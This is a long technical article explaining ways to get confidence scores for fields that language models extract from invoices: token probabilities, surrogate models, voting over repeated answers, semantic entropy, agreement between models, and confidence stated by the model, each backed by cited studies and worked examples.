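| 0.975 | 4 | 0.975 and 1.05 |

The true gap is 1, so March is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, times as likely as April. If no other month is plausible, April has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. With more candidates, the program has to find each one's gap from April, $g$, and add $e^{-g}$ to the denominator.

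Neither method works well on a full record, because the bias applies to every position in the reply. A bias on "3" could change the invoice number or the total before the model reaches the month. The user would have to ask for the month alone, as a one-token answer, which is a different request from the one that produced the record.

### How providers closed this route

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used the same access to extract some internal parameters of closed OpenAI models, and reports that OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. Even a model's 20 highest logits can leak details of its input, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), which gives providers another reason to hide them.

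OpenAI's change made the formula useless. In March 2024, a forum user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias still affected which token the model wrote but no longer affected the reported logprobs. *llm api probs*, an article about the formula, now opens with a note that its methods no longer apply for this reason. A program that still corrects for a bias of 3 would wrongly change the reported probability of "March" from 0.27 to 0.02, because the reported figure no longer includes the bias.

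In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked about the change and was told that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended.

Searching for the bias at which the answer flips does not require logprobs, so it can still work where a model accepts both a logit bias and a temperature of 0. OpenAI still offers biases from −100 to 100 on "supported" Chat Completions models, but its reasoning models have generally rejected these settings. The models that accept them often return logprobs, which makes the search unnecessary. At a fixed temperature of 1, the mix of answers shifts gradually as the bias changes, so it is simpler to repeat the request without a bias and count the answers. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would work without logit bias.

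### Using another model's probabilities

If a closed model does not provide token probabilities, a user can instead use those of a surrogate, a second model that does. A user can do this in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

One method is to have the surrogate, an open model, score the closed model's answer. A program gives the open model the same prompt and invoice, adds the closed model's record as if the open model had written it, and reads the probability of each token. The open model need not generate anything. The software must return probabilities for text the user supplies, which normally means running the model oneself. OpenAI's API once had this option, but Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI has removed it.

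The other is to have the surrogate answer the question itself and to use its confidence in its own answer. This is what Shrivastava and colleagues tested. They took answers from GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 and confidence from Llama 2 70B, without checking whether Llama's answer was the same. The questions covered law, medicine, physics, common sense and other subjects, with up to 250 questions per dataset. They compared the surrogate with stated confidence, a figure that the closed model writes when asked how sure it is:

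| | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.1% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of Llama 2 70B's probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of a weighted average of both | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The surrogate turned a useless score into a moderately good one for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it gained only 0.01 over stated confidence, too little to justify running a second model. Shrivastava and colleagues base their case for the surrogate mainly on a different measure, the average accuracy when the model may skip the questions with the lowest scores. On that measure, the surrogate beat GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets and raised the average from 80.5% to 82.1%.

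The weighted average is the more useful result for GPT-4. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence figures across all 12 datasets and gave 0.9 for half of the questions, so its stated confidence could not rank those questions against each other. The surrogate's probabilities are almost all different, and giving them a weight of 0.1%, which does little more than break ties, raised the AUROC to 0.69.

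A surrogate model's probabilities can stand in for a closed model's because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Shrivastava and colleagues compared which questions GPT-4 and possible surrogates answered correctly, and found a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B and 0.19 with the smaller Llama 2 13B. A surrogate's probabilities can be useful even when its answers are often wrong. Llama 2 13B was right only 47.2% of the time, but its probabilities were still about as good as the closed models' stated confidence, or better.

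This should also hold for invoices when the difficulty is in the document, because a smudged digit, an ambiguous date or three amounts with similar labels should lower any model's confidence.

Surrogate confidence should fail when the closed model makes an error that the surrogate would not. If GPT-4 skips a line item that Llama would have copied correctly, the user can't detect the omission from Llama's confidence in its own list. It should also fail when both models make the same mistake with confidence, such as returning the subtotal. A possible example is TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the surrogate's AUROC for GPT-4 was about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence.

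A large gap in ability between the surrogate and the closed model may also be a problem. In the table, the surrogate's AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.66 as the closed model's accuracy rises further above Llama's 58.8%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect a decline because a weak surrogate has low confidence on many questions that a stronger model answers easily. All these models are from 2023, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current pair would perform.

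None of the 12 datasets involves extraction, where the difference between the two designs matters more. Suppose the closed model returns 3 April and the surrogate returns 4 March with a probability of 0.95. If the buyer uses the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, the April date gets a score of 0.95 that was computed for the March date. If the surrogate scores the closed model's answer instead, the April date gets at most 0.05, and the buyer learns that the models disagree. Scoring the closed model's answer therefore looks better suited to extraction, but the AUROC figures above do not apply to that design.

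A surrogate model that would have written "Limited" gives "Ltd" a low probability, although both are correct. Long documents may also be too long for a small surrogate. A team can test whether a surrogate is worth using by scoring a few hundred records that people have already checked and calculating the AUROC for each field.

### What extraction products return

Extend, which sells extraction software, is phasing out a field-level score based on token probabilities, according to its documentation, *Confidence Scores*. Its lighter extraction processor never returned the score, and the main one has returned null in its place since version 4.6.0. Extend gives no reason for the change. It could break a customer's review process without raising an error, because a rule that sends low-scoring fields to a person never applies when the score is null.

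For new projects, Extend recommends a separate review agent that scores the results, together with a score from its OCR (optical character recognition) system, which turns page images into text. The OCR score cannot replace the old one by itself because it measures how reliably the software recognised the characters. It would help flag a smudged invoice number, but a clearly printed subtotal gets a high score even when the model returns it as the total due.

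Some newer models produce only structured answers, and at least one of them, Jev, also returns probabilities. TypeSafe AI announced Jev in September 2026. A program sends it text and typed questions, such as which of several listed options applies or whether a statement is true. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a summary of a talk by TypeSafe AI's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, the API returns values with probabilities so that software can act or defer depending on the probability.

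Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, explains that Jev produces all its answers in a single pass, in 70 to 500 milliseconds, instead of writing them token by token. This avoids two of the problems described above, because each option can be expressed in only one way and there is no written reasoning that could settle the answer beforehand.

Jev, however, can only choose from values it is given. To use it on the Northgate invoice, a program would first have to find the amounts on the page and then have Jev choose the total due from 1,000.00, 200.00 and 1,200.00. The purchase order field would need an option for "none of these". Goedecke also expects Jev to remain less capable than models that can reason, and rejects its developers' claim that it is immune to hallucination, because it can still choose the wrong option. TypeSafe calls its training method "Reinforcement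 Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but a buyer would still need to check the calibration on real invoices.

Goedecke suspects that an ordinary open model could do much the same. The program would write the start of the answer, up to `"choice": "`, and have the model generate one token from the permitted options. A team that runs the model itself can then read the probability of every option.

OpenAI released a similar service, the Decisions API, in October 2026. It uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers and accepts up to 400 questions per request. Its changelog entries do not mention probabilities, so anyone who wants them for a confidence score should first check whether an actual response includes them.

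## Agreement across repeated answers

A user who cannot see token probabilities can send the same request several times and count the answers. If 7 of 10 records date the Northgate invoice to 3 April, that date is the most common answer, and its agreement score of 0.7 estimates the probability that the model returns it. Unlike the token probabilities of a single answer, which depend on the reasoning that came before it, this estimate also reflects how often different reasoning leads to a different date.

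Voting comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a different group from the one behind STED. In their method, self-consistency, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer $m$ times. The program ignores the reasoning and picks the most common answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from run $i$, and $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if that answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. With 40 answers per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on school arithmetic, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of common-sense questions. Five or ten answers produced most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the answer's token probabilities gave 74.1% on arithmetic, so a user with black-box access loses no accuracy by counting votes equally.

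Voting amplifies the model's most likely answer. If each run returns the correct month, April, with probability 0.73, a majority of nine runs returns it 93% of the time. If the probability is only 0.45 and all other runs return March, the majority is right 38% of the time, which is worse than a single run. A correct value can win with less than half the votes when the wrong answers are scattered over many values, as they often are in arithmetic. But an invoice date usually has only two plausible readings, so the correct one usually needs more than half.

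### Voting on a record

A record has many fields, so the program votes on each one separately:

1. Send $n$ separate requests. Ten records in a single reply would not be independent, because the model could copy the first one.
2. Parse and validate each record, and set aside the invalid ones.
3. Normalise the values, so that 1200 and 1200.00 count as the same amount and "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word.
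4. Match up the items in lists, such as the line items of an invoice.
5. Take the most common value for each field, counting null as a value.
6. Divide that value's count by the number of valid records to get the agreement score, and send ties to a person.

Reports of the agreement score should include the number of valid records. If four of ten records are invalid and the other six agree, the score is 1.00 but is based on only six answers.

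The result can be a record that the model never returned:

| | Date | Total due | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 April | 1200.00 | INV-2071 |
| Answer 2 | 3 April | 1000.00 | null |
| Answer 3 | 4 March | 1200.00 | null |
| Vote | 3 April | 1200.00 | null |

Each answer has one error, and the vote removes all three. But voting can also produce a record that contradicts itself. Suppose three answers about another invoice give these amounts:

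| | Subtotal | VAT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1000 | 200 | 1200 |
| Answer 2 | 1000 | 100 | 1100 |
| Answer 3 | 900 | 200 | 1100 |
| Vote | 1000 | 200 | 1100 |

The amounts add up in every answer but not in the voted record. Voting should therefore treat fields that depend on one another, such as the three amounts, as a single value. In this example, no combination of amounts occurs twice, so the invoice goes to a person.

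List items need to be matched across answers before voting, because one missed item shifts the position of all the later ones. A program can match line items by description and amount, then count how many answers contain each item. Dropping every item found in fewer than half of the answers can remove correct items. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a certain line item, ten runs have a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once, but it will usually appear in fewer than half of them and be dropped. On long documents, where omissions are the main error, a reviewer should see these minority items.

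### The sampling error of ten answers

An agreement score is an estimate from a small sample. If the share is $\hat{p}$ and the number of answers is $n$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If 7 of 10 answers are April, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 0.14. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.89, so ten answers are too few to establish that the model favours April.

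When all the answers agree, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. A better approach is to ask how often the model could return something else without this showing up in the sample. If the chance of a different answer is $u$, all $n$ answers match with probability $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten answers the bound is about 26%. It falls slowly as the number of answers grows:

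| Answers | Standard error at a share of 0.7 | Upper bound on a different answer if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% |

A program can avoid scores of exactly 1 by adding one imaginary answer for the winning value and one against it. Ten out of ten then becomes 11/12, or 0.92, and three out of three becomes 4/5, or 0.80.

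All these figures describe what the model would answer, not what is on the invoice. If the model always returns the subtotal as the total due, more requests bring the agreement score closer to 1 even though the answer is wrong. An agreement score can work as a confidence score only if the model's errors tend to vary between runs.

### Agreement and accuracy in newer models

Wang and colleagues found that the share of matching answers rose with accuracy on school arithmetic, and suggested using that share as a measure of uncertainty. Newer models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, drew up to 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. On competition maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one answer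 to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost.

Loo considers this wasteful, but going from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the errors, which could be worth paying for if each error is a wrong payment. Flash-Lite's maths accuracy declined slightly beyond 15 answers, which Loo blames on extra wrong reasoning. But the experiment used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model may have caused the decline.

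Smaller models gain more from repeated answers. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), sampling sixteen answers per question raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 70.1% to 80.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 90.1% to 93.4% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

A large test of agreement as a confidence score comes from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, with 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. These are results on graduate-level science questions with four options. The first two rows cover the same questions, and so do the last two:

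| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong, all questions | Majority wrong, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answer only | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 59% | 42% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed most often, but its error rate was only four points lower when agreement was high. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the difference was twelve points. Ding suggests that training after the initial phase may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but did not test this.

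A smaller check on Claude models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions. Its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions, compared with 42% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was 20% on questions with high agreement, compared with 37% overall. The difference between the two models is uncertain because the check used only 48 questions, with ten answers to each.

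These error rates are far higher than should be expected on invoices, because the questions were chosen to be very hard. Part of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the model chose option D too rarely in either order. A few questions may also have wrong reference answers. The results are better evidence that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another, and that a more capable model's agreement score is not necessarily more informative.

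### Grouping answers by meaning

Exact matching underestimates agreement when a model can word the same value in several ways. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

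where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The result is 0 if all answers share one meaning, and it grows as they spread over more groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a small language model judges.

The original version gets $p(c)$ from token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for black-box access that uses each group's share of the answers instead, and found that it worked about as well.

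Suppose ten answers name the supplier as "Northgate Supplies Ltd" six times, "Northgate Supplies Limited" three times and "Northgate Holdings Ltd" once. Without grouping, the entropy is 0.90 and the top answer has a share of 0.6. Grouping the first two names lowers the entropy to 0.33 and raises the share to 0.9.

Grouping by meaning is most useful for names, addresses and descriptions of goods. Dates, amounts and invoice numbers need fixed comparison rules, because a language model might overlook the difference between INV-2071 and INV-2017. Grouping by meaning can also separate answers that should count as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers dated a television service's launch to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A schema that requires a full date avoids this problem.

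With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The study used open models from 2023 and questions on subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. In extraction the model always has the document, so the 0.790 may not apply.

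Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model may sometimes name the correct target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. They state that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

Another difference is that entropy describes the whole set of answers to a question, while the agreement score describes one answer. If seven of ten answers are April, April's agreement score is 0.7 regardless of the other three. The entropy is 0.61 if those three are all March, and 0.94 if each is a different date. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) call measures like entropy "uncertainty" and measures like the agreement score "confidence". They found that confidence was better at predicting whether an individual answer was right, so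 it suits a buyer who has to accept or reject a particular value.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the strict choice between "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity. One measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in both. "Northgate Supplies Ltd" and "Northgate Supplies Limited" share two of four words and score 0.5. Another is the probability, estimated by a small language model, that one answer implies the other. The confidence in answer $j$ can then be its average similarity to all $m$ answers, itself included:

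$$C_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}$$

If the similarity $w_{jk}$ is 1 for identical values and 0 for different ones, this is the agreement score, which is 0.7 for each April answer and 0.3 for each March answer. Lin and colleagues also tested measures that treat the answers as a network and estimate how many clusters it contains. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the formula for combining the similarities, and implication worked best.

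When the open model LLaMA answered trivia questions, keeping only the half of the questions with the best agreement scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Three answers per question were enough to get much of this gain. For an invoice, these scores are worth using only in free-text fields, such as a description of the work done.

### Ways to get different answers

The simplest way to get varied answers is to sample at a temperature above 0. Lin and colleagues note that all their measures fail at 0, because the answers are nearly identical whether they are right or wrong. Lowering the temperature only part of the way to 0 also inflates the score. In the first date example, April's share would rise from 0.73 at a temperature of 1 to about 0.88 at 0.5.

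Many new models no longer accept a temperature setting, but their answers to repeated requests still vary. Ding collected Claude's answers through separate requests, without any control over temperature. A user of Claude Fable 5.2, which appears to sample at a temperature of 1, can calculate agreement scores but cannot control how much the answers vary. Any cache in the user's own software has to be off, or the software may count the same stored reply ten times.

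A user can also vary the request itself:

| Change | What it can reveal | Risk on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | Values that depend on the wording | The new wording may describe a different field |
| Reorder the requested fields | Values that depend on earlier fields | Evidence may end up after the value it supports |
| Reorder the document | Values that depend on position | Amounts may lose their labels |
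| Use another model | Errors specific to one model | A weaker model may outvote a stronger one |

*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods, including paraphrasing and shuffling sentences. One study in the survey used a small statistical model to combine the similarities from six kinds of variation into a confidence estimate. Shuffling sentences makes little sense for an invoice, but reordering a long contract's appendices can be harmless. ExtractConf, a system described in *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), asks for each field's value in one request and, in the other, for whatever values stand out in the document.

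In tests by Wang and colleagues, voting over repeated samples from one prompt worked better than voting over answers to varied prompts. On school arithmetic, Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% with a single answer, 18.6% with a vote over three sets of examples, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the examples, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled answers. The prompt variants ran without random sampling, so their reasoning varied less. LaMDA is also a very old model.

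Changing the prompt is more useful as a check on the prompt. Suppose a buyer uses five wordings, runs each one twice, and gets April seven times and March three times. If one wording produces March both times, that wording may be at fault. The combined score of 0.7 is then an average over the wordings, not an estimate of the model's probability for any single prompt.

### Agreement between models

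A second model from another provider may not share the first one's habits. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested this on an extraction task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 48 fields for eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young patients, and a surgical resident graded the 384 pairs of values against a reference that people had prepared:

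| Grades | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 315 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| Different grades | 26 |

The paper states that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in its table add up to only 339 (88.3%).

Where the models agreed, they were fully correct 88% to 92% of the time, depending on how many of the 15 shared errors were the same wrong value. A reviewer who checked only disagreements would see the 26 fields with different grades but miss nearly all of the 28 partly correct ones. Most of the errors were missing minor details, such as a range that should have accompanied an average.

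GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields and Gemini in 21, and both were wrong in 15 of the same fields. If their errors were independent, they would share only one or two. Some fields were probably hard for any model, and a mistake in the reference would also make both models look wrong.

The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) reports 94% accuracy where two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, agreed. Single models typically reached about 80%.

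Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

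Two strong models are therefore a weaker check on each other than they might seem, even when different companies make them. Kim and colleagues did not establish the cause. The models may have been trained on similar data, and some wrong options are easier to mistake for the right answer than others. Northgate's subtotal, for example, is a round amount with a plausible label.

Shared errors also limit how much voting improves accuracy. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

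Results are somewhat better for reading text from images, where different models may misread different characters. In *Consensus Entropy* (2025), one of the best combinations of three models scored 93.0, compared with 92.6 for its strongest member alone. The gain is small, and picking the best of many combinations exaggerates it.

A second model is most useful for detecting errors specific to the first. If one model always reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March and another reads it as 3 April, ten answers from the first give an agreement score of 1.00, but one answer from the second reveals the ambiguity. A buyer should treat the disagreement as a reason for review, since two different answers give no majority.

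### The cost per record

Cost grows almost in proportion to the number of answers. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $1.97 for GPT-5.2 and $1.25 for Gemini 3 Pro, or about 25 and 16 cents per paper. One answer from each model therefore cost about 40 cents per paper. Ten answers from GPT-5.2 would cost $2.46 per paper, or about 5 cents for each of the 48 fields.

An invoice is much shorter. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens in that study. At those prices, a request with 1,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, most of them hidden reasoning, costs 1.7 cents. Requesting ten answers per invoice costs 17 cents, which raises the annual bill for 100,000 invoices from about $1,700 to $17,000. The requests can run at the same time, so ten answers need not take much longer than one.

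In a simulation on the answers Ding had collected, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the average number of answers from 50 to 19.8 without raising the error rate. A buyer could request three records for each invoice and get seven more only if any field differs. If 90% of invoices stop at three, the average is 3.7 answers per invoice.

Stopping after three matching answers gives weaker evidence, since the upper bound on the chance of a different answer is still 63%. If the model returns April with probability 0.73 and March otherwise, the first three answers are all April 39% of the time and all March 2% of the time. In both cases the program stops without detecting that the model's answers vary.

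Another way to save money is to send only the uncertain cases to a more expensive model, but this can lower accuracy. When Ding simulated sending questions with low agreement to GPT-4.1, accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question. GPT-4.1 cost more and was no more accurate on these questions.

### Agreement scores in products and research

Box, a company that stores and manages business documents, offers a confidence score for each extracted field. Its system collects several responses to the same request and uses how often each distinct value occurs to determine both the result and its score. Box also calibrates the scores to approximate the real chance that a value is correct. It lists most of the methods above for varying the responses: temperature, several candidates from one request, paraphrased prompts, shuffled fields and requests for only some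 of the fields.

A sample response in Box's developer guide gives a document title a score of 0.875 and a document type 0.5. The guide suggests these thresholds:

| Score | Level | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | High | Accept |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | Medium | Verify |
| Below 0.70 | Low | Review |

Box does not state how many responses it collects. A raw share of 0.875 would fit seven matches out of eight. With eight responses, a field could reach 0.90 before calibration only if all eight matched, and even if they did, the upper bound on the chance of a different answer would be 31%.

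Box warns that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer, and gives 0.70 as an example of a score too low for accepting financial data from invoices. It also notes that ambiguity can lower the score, as with a field called `company_name`, which on an invoice could mean the seller or the customer. Low agreement on one field across many invoices may therefore mean that the field needs a better description.

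The feature works with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's latest models no longer support temperature or multiple candidates per request, so a similar system built on them would have to send separate requests and rely on the models' default randomness or changes to the prompt to vary the answers.

Research pipelines use simpler rules. *MADP* (2026) runs several models on the same document, raises the confidence of values they agree on and sends discrepancies to a person. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025) measures reliability as the share of ten runs that return the most common value for a field, averaged over 116 fields.

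*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) labels a value "high" only if all runs match, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model did not have to derive or infer anything. The last two conditions can catch some errors that every run repeats. A similar rule would not label the date on the Northgate invoice "high" even if all ten answers were 3 April, because the model has to infer the order of day and month.

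## Confidence stated by the model

Asking the model to write a confidence figure next to each value is cheaper than requesting ten answers per invoice. It adds only a few output tokens per field and works with any model that returns text, including those with hidden token probabilities and a fixed temperature.

### Four ways to ask about the date

| Way of asking | Instruction | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
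| Number beside the field | "After each value, give the probability (0 to 1) that it is correct." | `"date": "2026-04-03", "date_confidence": 0.95` |
| Verbal scale | "Rate each value as almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost no chance." | `"date": "2026-04-03", "date_confidence": "likely"` |
| Several candidates | "Give the two most likely dates and the probability that each is correct." | 2026-04-03: 0.80, 2026-03-04: 0.18 |
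| Second request | "Someone read the date on this invoice as 3 April 2026. How likely is this to be correct?" | 0.85 |

The first three fit into the extraction request. The confidence field has to come after the value, or the model will rate a date it has not written yet. A schema can list the phrases of a verbal scale as an enum. A program should check that a numeric confidence is between 0 and 1, since not every provider can enforce the range.

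Asking the model for candidate values brings up 4 March, which a reviewer might not have considered. Xie and colleagues describe one method in which the model writes an argument for each candidate before assigning the probabilities. A second request has to include the invoice again, but it can cover all five values at once.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested confidence scales from 0–5 to 0–100 on seven models. For every model, confidence was more informative about correctness on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, although the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. On the 0–100 scale, the six models they studied most closely used only 15 to 28 different numbers.

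### How the number relates to the probabilities

A model generates its stated confidence token by token, as it does the date. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.73 to `04` as the month. The system adds `04` to the text, but not the 0.73. When the model reaches `"date_confidence": 0.`, it computes new probabilities for the next token, perhaps 0.6 for "95" and 0.3 for "9", and the system samples from these. Nothing in this process makes the stated number match 0.73. If the confidence figures that follow answers in the training data are usually high and round, the model is likely to produce such a figure here too.

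The confidence a model states can reflect its own evaluation of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of the open model Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions. The answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state just after the answer explained 38%. When they replaced that state with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer while producing it and retrieves the result when asked for its confidence. Even so, stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71 versus about 0.75).

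*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak match between stated and internal confidence on individual answers across 30 models and 10 tasks. Cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence without improving the match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models that could submit or withhold their answer after stating their confidence. Stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

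### A calibrated score that finds no errors

If a model gives each of 1,000 fields a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 right, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But because the scores are all the same, they can't be used to tell which fields are more likely to be wrong. A reviewer with time to check 100 fields can only pick them at random and will find about 5 of the 50 errors.

A second model also gets 950 fields right, but its confidence varies:

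| Stated confidence | Fields | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 880 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Its ECE is slightly worse, at 0.02, but its AUROC is 0.76. A reviewer who checks the 100 low-confidence fields finds 30 of the 50 errors. Discrimination (the ability to separate right from wrong values) matters more than calibration for deciding what to review.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

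Research on stated confidence in language models' own answers began with Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained GPT-3's answer and, as the confidence to learn, its accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better:

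| Source of confidence | Questions with several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same figure for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on questions such as "Name any prime number below 208", where token probability is split between many correct answers. It was no better than giving every answer the same confidence on multiplication and division. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which is useful for closed models that customers cannot train.

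Later work helps explain why such training carries over only partly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model whose confidence tracks consistency would report high confidence in Northgate's subtotal if it returned that amount as the total due in every run.

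### Two studies from 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked whether models trained on human feedback could state their confidence without special training. Such training tends to make token probabilities overconfident. Because the closed models did not provide those probabilities, the study estimated them by taking ten answers and counting how many matched. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

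| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated with one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated with four candidates | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

On all three datasets, stated confidence was better calibrated than the share of ten answers that agreed. Asking for four candidates helped greatly on the two harder datasets. Claude 1 was an exception, because when it gave only one answer, its stated confidence was worse calibrated than that share on the science and misconceptions datasets.

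Verbal scales worked about as well as numbers, but the results depended on how the phrases were converted to probabilities. Tian and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166 for GPT-3.5 on science questions when they converted its phrases using a survey of what people mean by them. The ECE fell to 0.064 when they instead used the model's measured accuracy for each phrase on other questions.

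Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models on eight datasets covering arithmetic, law, ethics and other subjects. Most confidence figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551. GPT-4 did better, at 0.180 and 0.627, but its stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers poorly.

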